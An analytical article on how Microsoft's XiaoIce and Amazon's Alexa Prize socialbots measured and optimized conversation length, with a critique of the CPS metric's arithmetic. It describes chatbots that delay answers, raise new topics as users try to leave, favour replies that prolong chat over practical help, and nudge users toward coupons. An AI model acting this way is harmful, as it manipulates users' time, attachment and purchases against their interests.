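# Conversation length as the objective of social chatbots before large language models

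## Social chatbots and why their makers wanted long conversations

A social chatbot is a program that people talk to for company or entertainment rather than to complete a task. Between 2014 and 2023, two large efforts treated long conversations as the sign that a chatbot was working. Microsoft tuned XiaoIce, a chatbot it launched in China, to increase the number of turns in each conversation. Amazon ran a contest, the Alexa Prize, in which university teams tried to build chatbots that could keep a person talking for 20 minutes. Most of this work came before large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, came to dominate the field.

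*From Eliza to XiaoIce*, a survey from Microsoft (Shum, He and Li, 2018), begins its account of programs for idle talk with ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in the user's sentences and turning them back as questions, and many users believed that a real person was answering. ELIZA and its successors aimed to pass the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a program succeeds if people who converse with it take it for a human. ALICE, a chatbot of the 1990s, won a prize for the most human-like system three times, but Shum and colleagues say it failed the full Turing test partly because programs of its kind could not keep up a dialogue for long.

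Other researchers used conversation to help people complete tasks. From the 1990s they built systems that gave flight information and planned trips, and in 2011 Apple released Siri, the first widely used personal assistant. The makers of these systems thought a good system should keep conversations short.

### Conversations meant to end and conversations meant to last

Shum and colleagues sort conversational systems by how many conversation-turns a session should take. A conversation-turn is one user message and the system's reply, and a session is one unbroken conversation. The average number of turns per session is called CPS (conversation-turns per session).

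| Type of system | Turns expected per session | Reason given by Shum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1 | The right link should appear at once; a second step counts as a failure |
| Personal assistant | 1 to 3 | The assistant may need to ask a clarifying question or two |
| Task completion (customer service, travel planning) | 3 to 7 | The system must collect details about the user and the product |
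| Social chatbot | 10 or more | A long conversation serves the user's need for affection and belonging |

These are design expectations, and Shum and colleagues give no data to support the cut-off points. The important change is in the last row, which sets a minimum number of turns for social chatbots but no maximum, whereas in the first three rows every additional turn needs a justification.

In an example from Shum and colleagues, a user asks XiaoIce for the time. The program has the answer but first replies with something related to the question. It gives the time only at the end of the exchange, then asks whether the user is planning a trip. This would be a defect in a personal assistant, but Shum and colleagues present it as good design because the detour may reveal more about what the user wants and it extends the conversation.

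### XiaoIce and the Alexa Prize

Microsoft launched XiaoIce ("Little Ice") on 29 May 2014. The fullest account comes from its developers, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*. They report that users added it to 1.5 million chat groups within 72 hours. XiaoIce ran inside existing messaging services, such as WeChat and QQ in China, and Microsoft released versions abroad as Rinna in Japan and Zo in the United States. Zhou and colleagues counted 660 million "active users" by July 2018, but they define these as subscribed users, so the figure does not show how many people talked to XiaoIce in a given week. Microsoft gave the program the character of an affectionate 18-year-old girl, and the stated goal was a companion with which users would form long-term emotional connections. As an example, the developers describe one man's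 sessions over about two months. He began by exploring the program's functions and within two weeks was discussing a Japanese comic with it. After seven weeks he was talking to it almost daily, and after nine weeks he turned to it first whenever he needed someone to talk to.

Amazon launched the Alexa Prize in 2016. The entrants, which Amazon calls socialbots, ran on its voice assistant Alexa, so members of the public talked to them aloud and could rate them afterwards. Zhou and colleagues describe the 2017 contest as an open competition to build bots that could converse on current events and other topics, a goal they consider close to their own. The contest let participants test their systems on real users, which Microsoft could already do at will. Zhou and colleagues also see a strong resemblance between XiaoIce and the 2017 winner, Sounding Board, which let users control the topic and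 drew on material its makers refreshed daily.

### Why count turns

A team that wants to improve a chatbot needs a way to tell whether a new version is better than the last. For a flight-booking system, the obvious measure is the share of users who end up with the right booking. Casual conversation has no such success rate. Someone who writes to a chatbot because they cannot sleep has not set a goal that an engineer could mark as reached or missed.

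Both Microsoft papers reject the traditional alternative, the Turing test. It measures whether a program can pass for human, but XiaoIce's developers wanted to know whether people had become attached to XiaoIce. A program may fool someone for five minutes without giving them a reason to return, and users may grow fond of a program they know isn't human. Zhou and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a woman tells XiaoIce that she knows it is a bot and is glad of its presence anyway.

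Turn counts also take almost no effort to collect. A chat service already records its messages, and counting them requires no questionnaire or judge. Human judgement is slower. For one pilot study, Zhou and colleagues had three people grade each reply from the competing systems over a few thousand dialogue sessions. By May 2018, XiaoIce had accumulated more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies, of which a panel of judges could have read only a small fraction.

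Microsoft adopted CPS as its success metric and also tracked the number of active users. Shum and colleagues give the reasoning: "The larger the CPS is, the better engaged the social chatbot is." They offer this as part of the definition and do not test it. CPS is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what one wants, and it is useful only as long as the two move together. People tend to talk longer with company they enjoy, but they also talk longer when they have to repeat themselves, and a log of turns looks the same in both cases. Zhou and colleagues knew of this problem and mention findings that a bland reply asking users what they mean can sometimes lengthen the current conversation.

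### The commercial motive

The stated purpose of these programs was companionship, but Microsoft also expected long conversations to help sell things. A personal assistant that offers services unasked has to guess what the user needs from a stored profile, the calendar and the user's location, and Shum and colleagues argue that this information is often too incomplete for a good guess. Microsoft reasoned that in a long conversation the user supplies the missing context, so the chatbot can recommend something "only when truly needed".

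Shum and colleagues give the example of a chat between a user and Rinna, the Japanese version of XiaoIce. The user mentions being hungry, and Rinna suggests a sweet snack. When the user doesn't know which kind, Rinna names its own favourite, a crisp biscuit, and the user says they would like to try one. Rinna adds that it has a coconut flavour, the user wonders what that tastes like, and Rinna tells the user to ask for a coupon. The user asks and receives one from a grocery store. Shum and colleagues say that Rinna held back the offer until the user's intention had become specific and clear.

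Their transcript supports a less flattering reading. The user was hungry but had no product in mind, and Rinna supplied the type of snack, the particular biscuit and even the words of the request. The additional turns may have revealed something the user already wanted or created the desire for it, and a redeemed coupon would not show which.

Shum and colleagues report that Rinna achieved "a much higher conversion rate" for the store than coupon markets or advertising campaigns in Japan. A conversion rate is the share of people who act on an offer. They give no number and do not name the store. They also do not compare long chats with short ones, so the claim, even if true, favours chatbots over advertisements but does not show whether the length of the chat mattered.

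Microsoft had hoped for this kind of business from the start. Rinna appeared on the Japanese messaging service LINE on 31 July 2015 and gained more than 300,000 contacts in its first week. Within weeks, Ken Sano, a business development manager at Microsoft, told The Japan Times (2015) how companies might use the technology. He said users had tired of accounts that only pushed promotions, and brands wanted accounts that engaged people, which would cost too much to do by hand. He acknowledged that the business version was unproven. It depended on whether client companies had enough good chat logs of their own, and a company might not forgive the odd replies that users found charming in Rinna's schoolgirl character.

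In September 2016 the convenience-store chain Lawson, one of the clients, put Rinna's engine behind Akiko, the cartoon shop assistant who fronted its LINE account. *企業アバターの効果* (西川 and 白井, 2017), a Japanese case study of Akiko, explains that people often sign up to a corporate account for a special offer and block it soon afterwards, and Lawson was attracted to Rinna because it knew users seldom blocked her. Once Akiko could chat, some customers who had blocked the account came back and new ones joined, though the study gives no figures for either group. Snack coupons occasionally appeared during conversations to bring people back to the chat.

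Lawson also valued the conversations themselves, because chat logs could indicate why customers bought something, while a loyalty card records only what they bought. In a tea promotion in May 2017, Akiko asked customers three questions and gave a free coupon only to those who said they had never drunk the brand. 西川 and 白井 report that Akiko could gather almost 700,000 survey responses in a single day. 白井 was a senior manager in Lawson's marketing division, so this is a participant's account, and it includes no conversion rate to compare with Microsoft's claim. It does show that a company had reasons to want customers to chat even when they bought nothing.

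### What "optimizing for length" can mean

Researchers who build chatbots often treat a conversation as a series of decisions. At each turn, the program's state is what the two sides have said so far and whatever the program has stored about the user. The program then uses a rule, called the dialogue policy, to pick an action, usually a reply. Zhou and colleagues write this as a = π(s), where s is the state, a the action and π the policy. Engineers can write a policy by hand, as a list of rules, or let a program learn one from data.

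A program that learns by trial and error also needs a reward, a number that it receives after acting and tries to make as large as possible over time. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) recommends rewarding question-answering systems for relevant answers in few turns, task-oriented systems for a high success rate in few turns, and social chatbots for user engagement, measured in CPS. Extra turns therefore count against the first two kinds of system but in favour of a social chatbot. XiaoIce was a social chatbot with more than 230 skills, most of them for answering questions or completing tasks, and a skill that did its job quickly could shorten the conversation. Gao and colleagues argue that useful skills earn the user's trust and so lead to more engagement in the long run, though Gao was defending a system he had helped develop.

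Chatbots of this period often collected many candidate replies to each message, some from a search through stored human conversations and some from a neural network that composed them word by word. A response ranker is a model that scores these candidates so that the program can send one with a high score. An A/B test is a trial in which a company splits its users at random between two versions of a system. Because the split is random, a clear difference between the groups in a measure such as turns per session must come from how the versions differ.

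With these tools a company can optimize a chatbot for length in three quite different ways.

The mildest way to optimize for conversation length is to keep the product changes that increase it. Engineers build a feature for whatever reason, run an A/B test, and release the feature if sessions get longer. No model learns from the turn counts. Features that cut conversations short still tend to be dropped, which steadily favors longer conversations, but only at the pace of product releases and only through ideas that engineers already had.

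Developers can also train the response ranker on conversation length. The logs record how many turns followed each reply, so the ranker can learn to predict that number and prefer the candidates with the highest predictions. Length then influences the choice of each message, not just the choice of which version to release. But because the ranker learns from correlations in old conversations, it may favor a reply only because talkative users happened to receive it.

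The most direct way to lengthen conversations is reinforcement learning with length as the reward. The program tries replies on users, receives, say, one point for each further message they send, and adjusts its policy to favour the replies that earned the most points over whole conversations. Because later turns also count, it could learn to delay an answer, or to raise a new subject just as the user is about to leave, even if no engineer had thought of doing so. Such training needs a great many conversations with real people, which Gao and colleagues warn can be expensive. They say developers therefore often train a reasonably good system on records of human conversation first, then improve it with reinforcement learning.

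Published descriptions do not always make clear which method a team used. Zhou and colleagues use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning when they describe social chat as a decision process with expected CPS, an average over many users and usually several months, as the reward. In the same passage they describe "an iterative, trial-and-error approach" to developing XiaoIce, which could equally mean that the engineers did the trial and error themselves. Microsoft optimized XiaoIce for CPS on either reading, but this does not by itself establish that a model ever learned from a turn count.

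## How conversation length was counted

Engineers computed Microsoft's target metric for XiaoIce from chat logs. Its value depends on how they counted turns, sessions and users, so different counting rules could reverse a comparison between two chatbots.

### Turns, sessions and users

If T is the number of conversation-turns in XiaoIce's logs and S is the number of sessions, then:

CPS = T / S

One session of 30 turns and two sessions of 3 turns give a CPS of 36 / 3 = 12, although none of the three was close to 12 turns long.

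The figure Microsoft tried to raise was expected CPS. In probability theory, the expected value of a quantity is its average over all the cases that could occur. Nobody can observe that directly, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it with the conversations of millions of active users, typically over one to six months:

expected CPS ≈ all turns in the period / all sessions in the period

This formula gives every session equal weight, so a person who chats daily counts about 30 times as much as a person who chats once a month. Microsoft may instead have averaged each user's sessions first and then averaged across users, since the published description fits either procedure.

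The second measure is the number of active users:

NAU = number of different users who count as active

Companies usually count people as active if they have used a product within the past day or month, whereas Microsoft's published figures count subscribers.

These quantities fit together in a simple identity:

total turns = users × sessions per user × CPS

Zhou and colleagues say they commonly judged A/B tests by expected CPS and NAU, and also asked users for explicit feedback on new features. The two measures give the first and last factors of the identity, but not the middle one, which is how often each person came back.

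Published totals allow a rough estimate of turns and sessions per user. In early 2018 Shum and colleagues reported that XiaoIce had more than 100 million unique users and more than 30 billion turns. That is about 300 turns per user, or 13 sessions at 23 turns each, since the launch in 2014. Using the 660 million subscribers of July 2018 instead gives about 45 turns per person, or two sessions in four years. The two user counts are hard to reconcile, since Microsoft's own history of the product gives 500 million active users for August 2017, months before Shum and colleagues reported 100 million. Perhaps one person who followed XiaoIce on several platforms counted as several subscribers.

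The word "conversation" is also unreliable in these totals. Zhou and colleagues say XiaoIce had held more than 10 billion conversations by August 2015, but these were probably single turns. At even 5 turns per conversation, there would have been 50 billion turns, well above the total Shum and colleagues gave more than two years later.

### Six generations of XiaoIce

Zhou and colleagues divide XiaoIce's first four years into six generations and give an average CPS for each.

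| Generation | Launch | Countries | CPS | Active users (subscribed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | China | 5 | 2.9 million |
| 2 | July 2014 | China | 7 | 5 million |
| 3 | August 2015 | China, Japan | 19 | 20 million |
| 4 | August 2016 | China, Japan, US | 23 | 150 million |
| 5 | August 2017 | China, Japan, US, India, Indonesia | 23 | 500 million |
| 6 | July 2018 | China, Japan, US, India, Indonesia | 23 | 660 million |

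CPS more than quadrupled between the first generation and the fourth, and most of the gain came between the second and third. It then stayed at 23 while the number of subscribers more than quadrupled.

Zhou and colleagues regard the flat stretch as an achievement because Microsoft was adding skills that finish a task in a few turns, such as switching on a lamp, which should have pulled the average down. They credit improvements in how XiaoIce chose its replies, which the next section describes, with holding CPS at 23. They may be right, but the table isn't enough to confirm it, because the features, the platforms and the users all changed from one generation to the next. The first generation's average comes from two months when millions of people were trying something new, and many may have typed a few messages and left. Later averages include people who had stayed for years and a much larger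 number of newcomers.

It is also unclear which countries the later averages cover. Shum and colleagues present the CPS of 23 as a figure for China. Zhou and colleagues list five countries for the last two generations but give only one CPS for each. If the later averages still cover only China, the launches in India and Indonesia did not contribute to the plateau.

### XiaoIce against Alexa and human conversation

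Zhou and colleagues compare XiaoIce's 23 turns with 1 to 3 for personal assistants, 9 for conversations between people, and 14.6 for Amazon's socialbots. They conclude that XiaoIce did significantly better than other chatbots and even humans.

Zhou and colleagues say that even the first XiaoIce, at 5 turns, outperformed the assistants. But the assistants' 1 to 3 turns is also the range that Shum and colleagues set as the target for an assistant, so this comparison is the easiest to discount.

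The figure of 9 turns for human conversation comes from Microsoft's own user study. Zhou and colleagues do not say, when they make the comparison, whether the people were friends or strangers, or how the study split their messages into turns and sessions. These choices can change the result considerably. People often send three short messages in a row before the other person answers, which could count as one turn or three. Two close friends who text each other five times a day, but never for more than six turns at a stretch, could look less engaged by CPS than a stranger trying out a chatbot. The human figure is also below the minimum of 10 that Shum and colleagues set for a social chatbot.

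The Alexa figure of 14.6 turns has a clearer origin in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018), Amazon's report on the second Alexa Prize. The report gives an average of 12.6 turns across all the socialbots at the end of the semifinals in August 2018. The 14.6 figure appears to be a later average, taken after the weaker teams had left the contest. It was 54% higher than the average when the contest opened, so Zhou and colleagues could have found a figure below 10 a few months earlier.

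Amazon seems to have counted turns in the same way as Microsoft. Khatri and colleagues had annotators grade the socialbots' responses in about 15,000 conversations containing 160,000 utterances, each paired with a response. That is 10.7 pairs of utterance and response per conversation, close to the average of 10.1 turns they report for the 2017 contest. If Amazon had counted single utterances, its 14.6 turns would be about 7 pairs, and XiaoIce's lead would be larger.

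The users behind the two averages had much less in common. XiaoIce's users had chosen to add it to a messaging service and could return to the same character every day. Alexa customers in the United States said "Alexa, let's chat" and Amazon connected them to one of eight socialbots. The bots had to remain anonymous during the contest, so users couldn't ask for one they liked by name.

According to *Athena 2.0* (2021), a university team's description of its socialbot, Alexa users often entered the Alexa Prize by accident, which produced many conversations of only one or two turns. Khatri and colleagues do not mention removing such conversations from their averages. If accidental launches averaged 1.5 turns and made up a third of all conversations, the rest would have averaged about 21 turns. If they made up 39%, the rest would have averaged 23, the same as XiaoIce's conversations. Nobody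 has published the true share, so these figures show only how much the comparison depends on it.

Sessions also ended differently on the two services. An Alexa user could leave a socialbot at any time, and Alexa then asked for a rating, so each conversation had a definite end. People who text a chatbot usually stop replying without signing off, so the software has to infer from silence that the session is over. Zhou and colleagues define CPS without specifying how long that silence must last. Depending on the cutoff, a user who exchanges 10 turns at lunch and 10 more an hour later has had either one session of 20 turns or two sessions of 10.

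Zhou and colleagues mention a 30-minute timeout for each session, which they describe as a health measure. They also list one conversation of 7,151 turns that lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes. A strict 30-minute limit would have split that conversation into 60 sessions of about 119 turns each. Either Microsoft added the limit afterwards or the record does not follow the same rule as the average. With so many differences, we cannot conclude from the gap between 23 and 14.6 that the same person would have talked longer to XiaoIce than to an Alexa socialbot.

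### Minutes, medians and accidental launches

Amazon set its goal in minutes, but the time per turn can vary between conversations. According to *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's report on the 2017 Alexa Prize, the finalists had a median of 11 turns and a median duration of 1 minute 53 seconds, or roughly ten seconds per turn. One XiaoIce chat that Shum and colleagues reproduce had 34 turns in 31 minutes, or almost a minute per turn. The duration of a text chat also includes time when the user is away.

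A socialbot that reads out longer replies adds minutes to a conversation even if the user says no more than before. Rapid exchanges add turns faster than minutes. Khatri and colleagues found that the number of turns rose by 20–25% between the first and second contests while duration rose by 35–40%, and they inferred that the conversations had become more meaningful. By their figures, the time per turn grew by 8–17%, an increase that wordier socialbots would also have produced.

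The choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of unit. The mean is the total divided by the number of conversations, so a few very long conversations can raise it. The median is the length of the middle conversation when they are ordered from shortest to longest. The 90th percentile is the length that only the longest tenth of conversations exceed.

The median, mean and 90th percentile were far apart in the 2017 contest. *Conversational AI* gives a median of 1 minute 35 seconds and a 90th percentile of 5 minutes 43 seconds for all 15 socialbots by the end of the semifinals. It also reports over 40,000 hours of conversation for the whole contest, and *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports over a million conversations. Dividing the hours by the number of conversations suggests a mean of about 2 minutes 24 seconds, well above the median, though both totals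 are rounded and cover a longer period than the median does.

The size of the 2017 finalists' improvement also depends on the measure. Over the contest, their median duration rose by 14%, while their 90th percentile rose by 56.8%, to 8 minutes 8 seconds. Most of the gain was among people already inclined to talk for a long time. Khatri and colleagues treat the 90th percentile as a sign of how long a highly interested user might stay, which is useful to know but has little to do with the ordinary user.

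Accidental launches affect each measure differently. Suppose a socialbot holds 100 intended conversations: 40 of 8 turns, 40 of 16 and 20 of 50. Users then launch it by accident 50 more times, for one turn each.

| | Intended conversations only | With 50 accidental launches |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.6 turns | 13.4 turns |
| Median | 16 turns | 8 turns |
| 90th percentile | 50 turns | 50 turns |

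The mean drops by about a third and the median by half, although the people who wanted a conversation talked no less than before. The 90th percentile does not change here, though it would fall slightly with a smoother spread of lengths. It is therefore a better guide when many launches are accidental, but it does not describe the typical experience.

Athena's developers removed very short conversations before analysing the rest. For the remaining conversations in the 2021 semifinals, *Athena 2.0* reports a mean of 17 turns and a median of 24. A few very long conversations normally push the mean above the median, so the paper may have swapped the two columns. In an A/B test of how Athena chose topics, the team kept only conversations of at least 6 turns in which Athena had proposed a topic. These averaged 35 turns for one version and 38 for the other. Athena's average could thus look very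 different depending on which conversations the team included.

CPS is a mean, so it has the same weakness. XiaoIce's record conversation of 7,151 turns contributes as many turns as 311 average sessions. One such conversation barely changes the mean across millions of users, but a large group of very heavy users would raise it noticeably.

### Whether long averages prevent gaming

A measure of activity can rise because a service has become worse. Kohavi (2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug showed users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. Bland questions from a chatbot could similarly inflate CPS.

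Zhou and colleagues argue that their method "eliminates many possibilities of gaming the metric" because it averages over months. They reason that few people will want to talk again to a chatbot that always gives bland answers, so both CPS and NAU should fall in the long run.

To test this argument, suppose an ordinary chatbot has 1,000 users who each hold 4 sessions a month, with 20 turns per session. A second chatbot stalls with bland questions and gets 24 turns per session, but 40% of its users leave after the first month.

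| Over two months | Ordinary chatbot | Stalling chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users in month 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users in month 2 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Sessions | 8,000 | 6,400 |
| Total turns | 160,000 | 153,600 |
| CPS | 20 | 24 |

The stalling chatbot has the higher CPS, even though it has lost 400 people. Those who left hold no further sessions, so they add neither turns nor sessions to the average. Even over six months, CPS stays at 24 if the remaining 600 users carry on in the same way, while total turns fall to 384,000, compared with the ordinary chatbot's 480,000. Of Microsoft's two measures, only NAU reflects the lost users.

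Zhou and colleagues are right about users who grow bored but stay. If the 600 remaining users cut their sessions to 12 turns in the second month, the stalling chatbot's two-month CPS falls to 19.5, slightly below the ordinary chatbot's. Anyone who ended the test after one month would have chosen the wrong version. Averaging over a longer period therefore protects against replies that shorten later sessions, but not against replies that make users leave.

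CPS can even rise because users leave, without anyone talking longer than before. Suppose that 600 users average 24 turns per session and 400 average 14, and that all have the same number of sessions. CPS is then 20. If the 400 stop using the chatbot, CPS rises to 24, and a team tracking only CPS would see an improvement.

NAU can reveal such a loss only if "active" refers to recent use. Under Zhou and colleagues' published definition, the 400 people who stopped writing would still count as long as they remained subscribed. New subscribers could also hide the departures by keeping the total rising. Microsoft may have used a stricter count in its A/B tests, where it could compare two groups that started at the same size, but its published totals don't show how many people left.

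CPS can also fall when a chatbot becomes more useful. Suppose a user who has four 20-turn chats a month discovers that XiaoIce can report the weather, and asks about it once in a separate 2-turn session. Her total rises from 80 turns to 82, but her CPS drops from 20 to 82 / 5 = 16.4. If she had asked during one of her chats, her CPS would have gone up.

Microsoft expected chats to grow longer later and make up for such falls in CPS. For this user's CPS to return to 20, her four chats would have to grow to 24.5 turns each, an increase of more than a fifth. Longer chats may similarly have offset short commands while XiaoIce's CPS was flat. If one session in ten was a 2-turn command to a lamp or a speaker, the other nine must have averaged about 25 turns to keep CPS at 23. A flat CPS could equally mean that few people used the new skills.

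Used together, and with an honest count of active users, CPS and NAU would expose a chatbot that relies on bland questions. They would not expose one that people become too attached to, because attachment raises CPS and keeps users active. Suppose 50 of the ordinary chatbot's 1,000 users began to talk to it every day, for 30 sessions a month of 40 turns each, while the other 950 behaved as before. NAU would stay at 1,000 and CPS would rise from 20 to 25.7, with the 50 users accounting for 44% of all turns. If Microsoft averaged by user instead of by session, the figure would still rise, but only to 21. Zhou and colleagues themselves worry that a user might become addicted to XiaoIce or withdraw from everyone else, but their two measures would be the same whether the 50 had found good company or had stopped seeing their friends.

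## How XiaoIce chose replies that kept a conversation going

CPS is calculated from finished sessions, but XiaoIce had to choose its replies one at a time during a session. Microsoft's preference for long conversations could therefore only take effect through those choices. Zhou and colleagues describe how XiaoIce made them in enough detail to follow a single message through the process.

### From a message to a reply

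In one example, a 25-year-old salesman is chatting with XiaoIce, which has called the singer Ashin its idol. He writes, "You like Ashin that much, huh?"

XiaoIce's dialogue manager keeps a record of the session. The record starts empty, and at each turn the manager adds the user's message and XiaoIce's reply, the people and things mentioned in them, and labels for the user's emotional state.

Another component, the empathy module (Microsoft's term is "empathetic computing"), rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense on its own. The salesman's message already names the singer and needs no change. When he next writes that he neither likes nor dislikes "him", the module replaces the pronoun with "Ashin". A few turns later he accepts the offer of a song with "Okay", and the module expands this into a request that names the song. Without this step, the program would have to search for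 replies to "okay", which people say in many different contexts.

The module then describes the user. It labels the topic (music, Ashin), the intent of the message, the user's opinion of the topic and his mood, which has moved from sad and nervous to neutral. It adds what XiaoIce has stored about his age, job, interests and personality. Hand-written rules turn this into a description of a suitable reply, which here should stay on the topic, sound happy and positive, and suit the character of an 18-year-old girl who likes music. Together these make up the dialogue state:

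s = (Q<sub>c</sub>, C, e<sub>Q</sub>, e<sub>R</sub>)

Q<sub>c</sub> is the rewritten message, C is the conversation so far, e<sub>Q</sub> describes the user, and e<sub>R</sub> describes the reply the program is looking for.

Next, the program chooses a skill. Plain text normally goes to Core Chat, the part of XiaoIce that handles open conversation, and a picture goes to Image Commenting. A command such as a request for the weather triggers the matching skill, and a message with extremely negative sentiment can trigger a comforting skill. If several skills qualify, the program chooses based on its confidence in each, fixed priorities and the context. It usually lets a running skill finish.

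The salesman's message goes to Core Chat, which gathers candidate replies from three sources:

- A database of paired messages and replies supplies up to 400 candidates. The program looks for stored messages that resemble the new one and takes the replies that followed them.
- A neural network writes up to 20 candidates word by word. For the message about Ashin, Zhou and colleagues give "why not?" as an example of its output. The network takes XiaoIce's character into account, so it keeps giving 18 as its age, where an ordinary network might answer 16 and then 18.
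- A collection of sentences from public lectures and news reports supplies up to 400 more. These sentences were not replies to anything, so the program searches for them by topic. A question about Beijing also brings up sentences about the Great Wall, because people often mention the two in the same conversation.

A response ranker, which is a boosted tree (a model that adds up the results of many small decision trees), then scores up to 820 candidates. The score depends on how well a candidate fits the message, the conversation so far and the description of a suitable reply. For candidates from the paired database, it also depends on how closely the stored message matches the new one. The program picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold, so two people who send the same message may get different replies. The salesman gets the reply "Why not? You don't like him?"

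Shum and colleagues describe a somewhat different ranker, which scored candidate replies by how well they matched the user's interests and sent the highest-scoring one. They also explain that XiaoIce could steer a conversation by favouring candidates closer to a target topic at every turn, so that the subject changed gradually over several replies.

### The decision model and what Microsoft built

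Zhou and colleagues present this process as a Markov decision process with options. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards, in which each action leads to a new state with some probability. In a chat, the new state depends mainly on the user's reply. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant from the past.

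*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extended the standard reinforcement learning model with options, which are policies that can run for several steps. In XiaoIce, each skill is an option. A top-level policy chooses the skill, and the skill's own policy chooses the replies until the skill finishes or another takes over. The chat with the salesman begins in General Chat, moves to Music Chat at turn 4, reaches a song-playing skill at turn 15 and ends with a ticket-booking skill from turn 18.

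The reward is expected CPS. Zhou and colleagues do not say how they would divide it among individual turns, but the simplest way is to give one point per turn. For a session of T turns:

r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>T</sub> = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = T

The best policy then maximizes the expected value of T, which is the expected CPS. The total stops growing when the session ends, so it doesn't increase if the user comes back the next day.

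XiaoIce was less unified than this model. Its top-level policy was a set of triggers; some were keyword rules and others were trained classifiers. Microsoft's engineers wrote the conversation rules for most of the skills by hand. The rankers used supervised learning, meaning they learned from labeled examples. The engineers used A/B tests to decide whether a new component was an improvement.

Zhou and colleagues describe no component that learned its policy from rewards during live conversations. They say the effectiveness of a unified framework for building such a system "remains to be proved". They add that the team could have optimized the parts together with reinforcement learning if it had been able to model what users find rewarding in a conversation. By "trial-and-error", then, they very likely mean that the engineers tried things and kept what worked.

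The engineers evaluated individual skills by more than CPS. They first had recruits try a skill in a lab study, where they could measure turns per session, user ratings and the share of tasks completed. After release, they monitored how many people used the skill and how often, because they considered any one skill unlikely to change XiaoIce's overall CPS much. Microsoft could retire a skill that did poorly, and sometimes brought a retired one back.

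### Grading replies by whether they would keep people talking

Conversation length had a more direct influence on Core Chat, through the labels that trained its ranker. People graded replies in about 50,000 dialogues on a three-point scale:

- 0 for a reply that lacks empathy or has little to do with the message, and is likely to end the conversation
- 1 for an acceptable and relevant reply that is likely to keep the conversation going
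- 2 for an empathetic reply that suits XiaoIce's character, delights the user and is likely to "drive the conversation"

One of the published examples begins with a user who says that their stomach hurts.

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| Exercise is good for your health. | 0 |
| Have you been drinking hot water? | 1 |
| Come and talk to me, just distract yourself. | 2 |

The first reply is general health advice that ignores the pain. The second is relevant, since hot water is a common home remedy in China, and the user can easily answer it. The third offers only more conversation with XiaoIce, yet it gets the highest grade. Someone grading for practical help might well have given the highest grade to the second.

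The other examples are less self-serving. When a user says "I feel so stupid", the reply graded 2 is that lots of smart people say this about themselves. Advice to study more gets a 1, and a remark about the intelligence of elephants gets a 0. The best reply contains no question or invitation, and a friend might say the same thing. The graders seem to have valued warmth and wit at least as much as explicit attempts to prolong the chat.

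The scale combines relevance, empathy and the likelihood of a longer conversation in one score, but a reply can have some of these qualities without the others. If a user writes that they are tired and want to sleep, "Sleep well" is relevant and empathetic but likely to end the conversation. It deserves a 2 by one part of the definition and a 0 by another. Zhou and colleagues do not say how they told graders to handle such cases.

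The grades were also predictions, and nobody checked whether users had stopped talking after a reply graded 0. A pilot study of the candidate sources allows a rough check. Three judges graded replies from three systems that used the same ranker, in about 4,000 dialogue sessions.

| Source of candidates | Average grade | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired database only | 0.87 | 35.0% | 42.9% | 22.1% |
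| Neural network only | 0.40 | 66.6% | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| Both | 1.09 | 23.1% | 44.6% | 32.3% |

Even the best system got a grade of 0 for 23.1% of its replies. XiaoIce's sessions averaged 23 turns, so about 1 in 23 turns, or 4.3%, was the last in its session. If live replies earned similar grades, at most 4.3 / 23.1, or about 19%, of the replies graded 0 can have ended a conversation. Users usually kept talking after a poor reply, perhaps because they had come to expect a few.

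### Image comments and labels from the logs

Microsoft used the same scale for comments on pictures, but the grades came from XiaoIce's logs. The training set had 28 million images with six comments each, too many for people to grade. Zhou and colleagues say the grades depended on "how many times users follow the comments". For the examples graded 0, they sampled pairs of images and comments at random.

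As with the text replies, a question about a picture did not automatically receive the top grade of 2. For a photograph of a tourist posing as if holding up the Leaning Tower of Pisa, "Should I help hold it?" received a 2, naming the tower received a 1, and "I really want to go home" received a 0. For another picture, a joke about not trusting codes from unknown sources received a 2, while the question "What is this?" received a 1.

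This is the clearest case in which a XiaoIce model learned from what users did after a reply. It cannot be called training on conversation length, which other teams later tried, because Zhou and colleagues do not say whether they counted the users who answered a comment or all the messages that followed. A grade of 0 does not mean that a user lost interest, because those pairs were random. The picture may also prompt a follow-up more than the comment does, since someone who has just sent a photo of a new puppy will probably keep talking about it whatever XiaoIce says.

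### Changing the subject and covering for a missing answer

The ranker chose among replies to the user's latest message. A separate component, the topic manager, decided at every turn whether to move the conversation to something else. It was meant to step in when XiaoIce knew too little about a topic or when the user was getting bored, and its classifier relied on three signals:

- Core Chat had failed to find a valid reply and had used a fallback.
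- XiaoIce's reply only repeated the user's words or added no new information.
- The user's messages were becoming bland, such as "OK", "I see" or "go on".

Two of the three signals concern XiaoIce's failures. In those cases, changing the subject moved the conversation away from something XiaoIce could not discuss, and the user might not notice that it had run out of replies.

The third signal is ambiguous, because "OK" may mean that the topic is dull or that the user is busy, content or ready to stop. The topic manager could respond in every case by introducing a new subject, which gives a user who is about to leave a reason to stay. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the signs that a new topic was needed included the user saying he was going to bed.

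New topics came from a database of popular discussions on sites such as Instagram and the Chinese forum Douban. A second ranker ranked topics higher if they were related to the conversation but had not yet come up. It also took into account whether a topic was fresh, popular and likely to interest this user, and how often other users had accepted it when XiaoIce suggested it. Past reactions could therefore influence later suggestions, although the training labels came from people who had marked the topics in 50,000 sessions.

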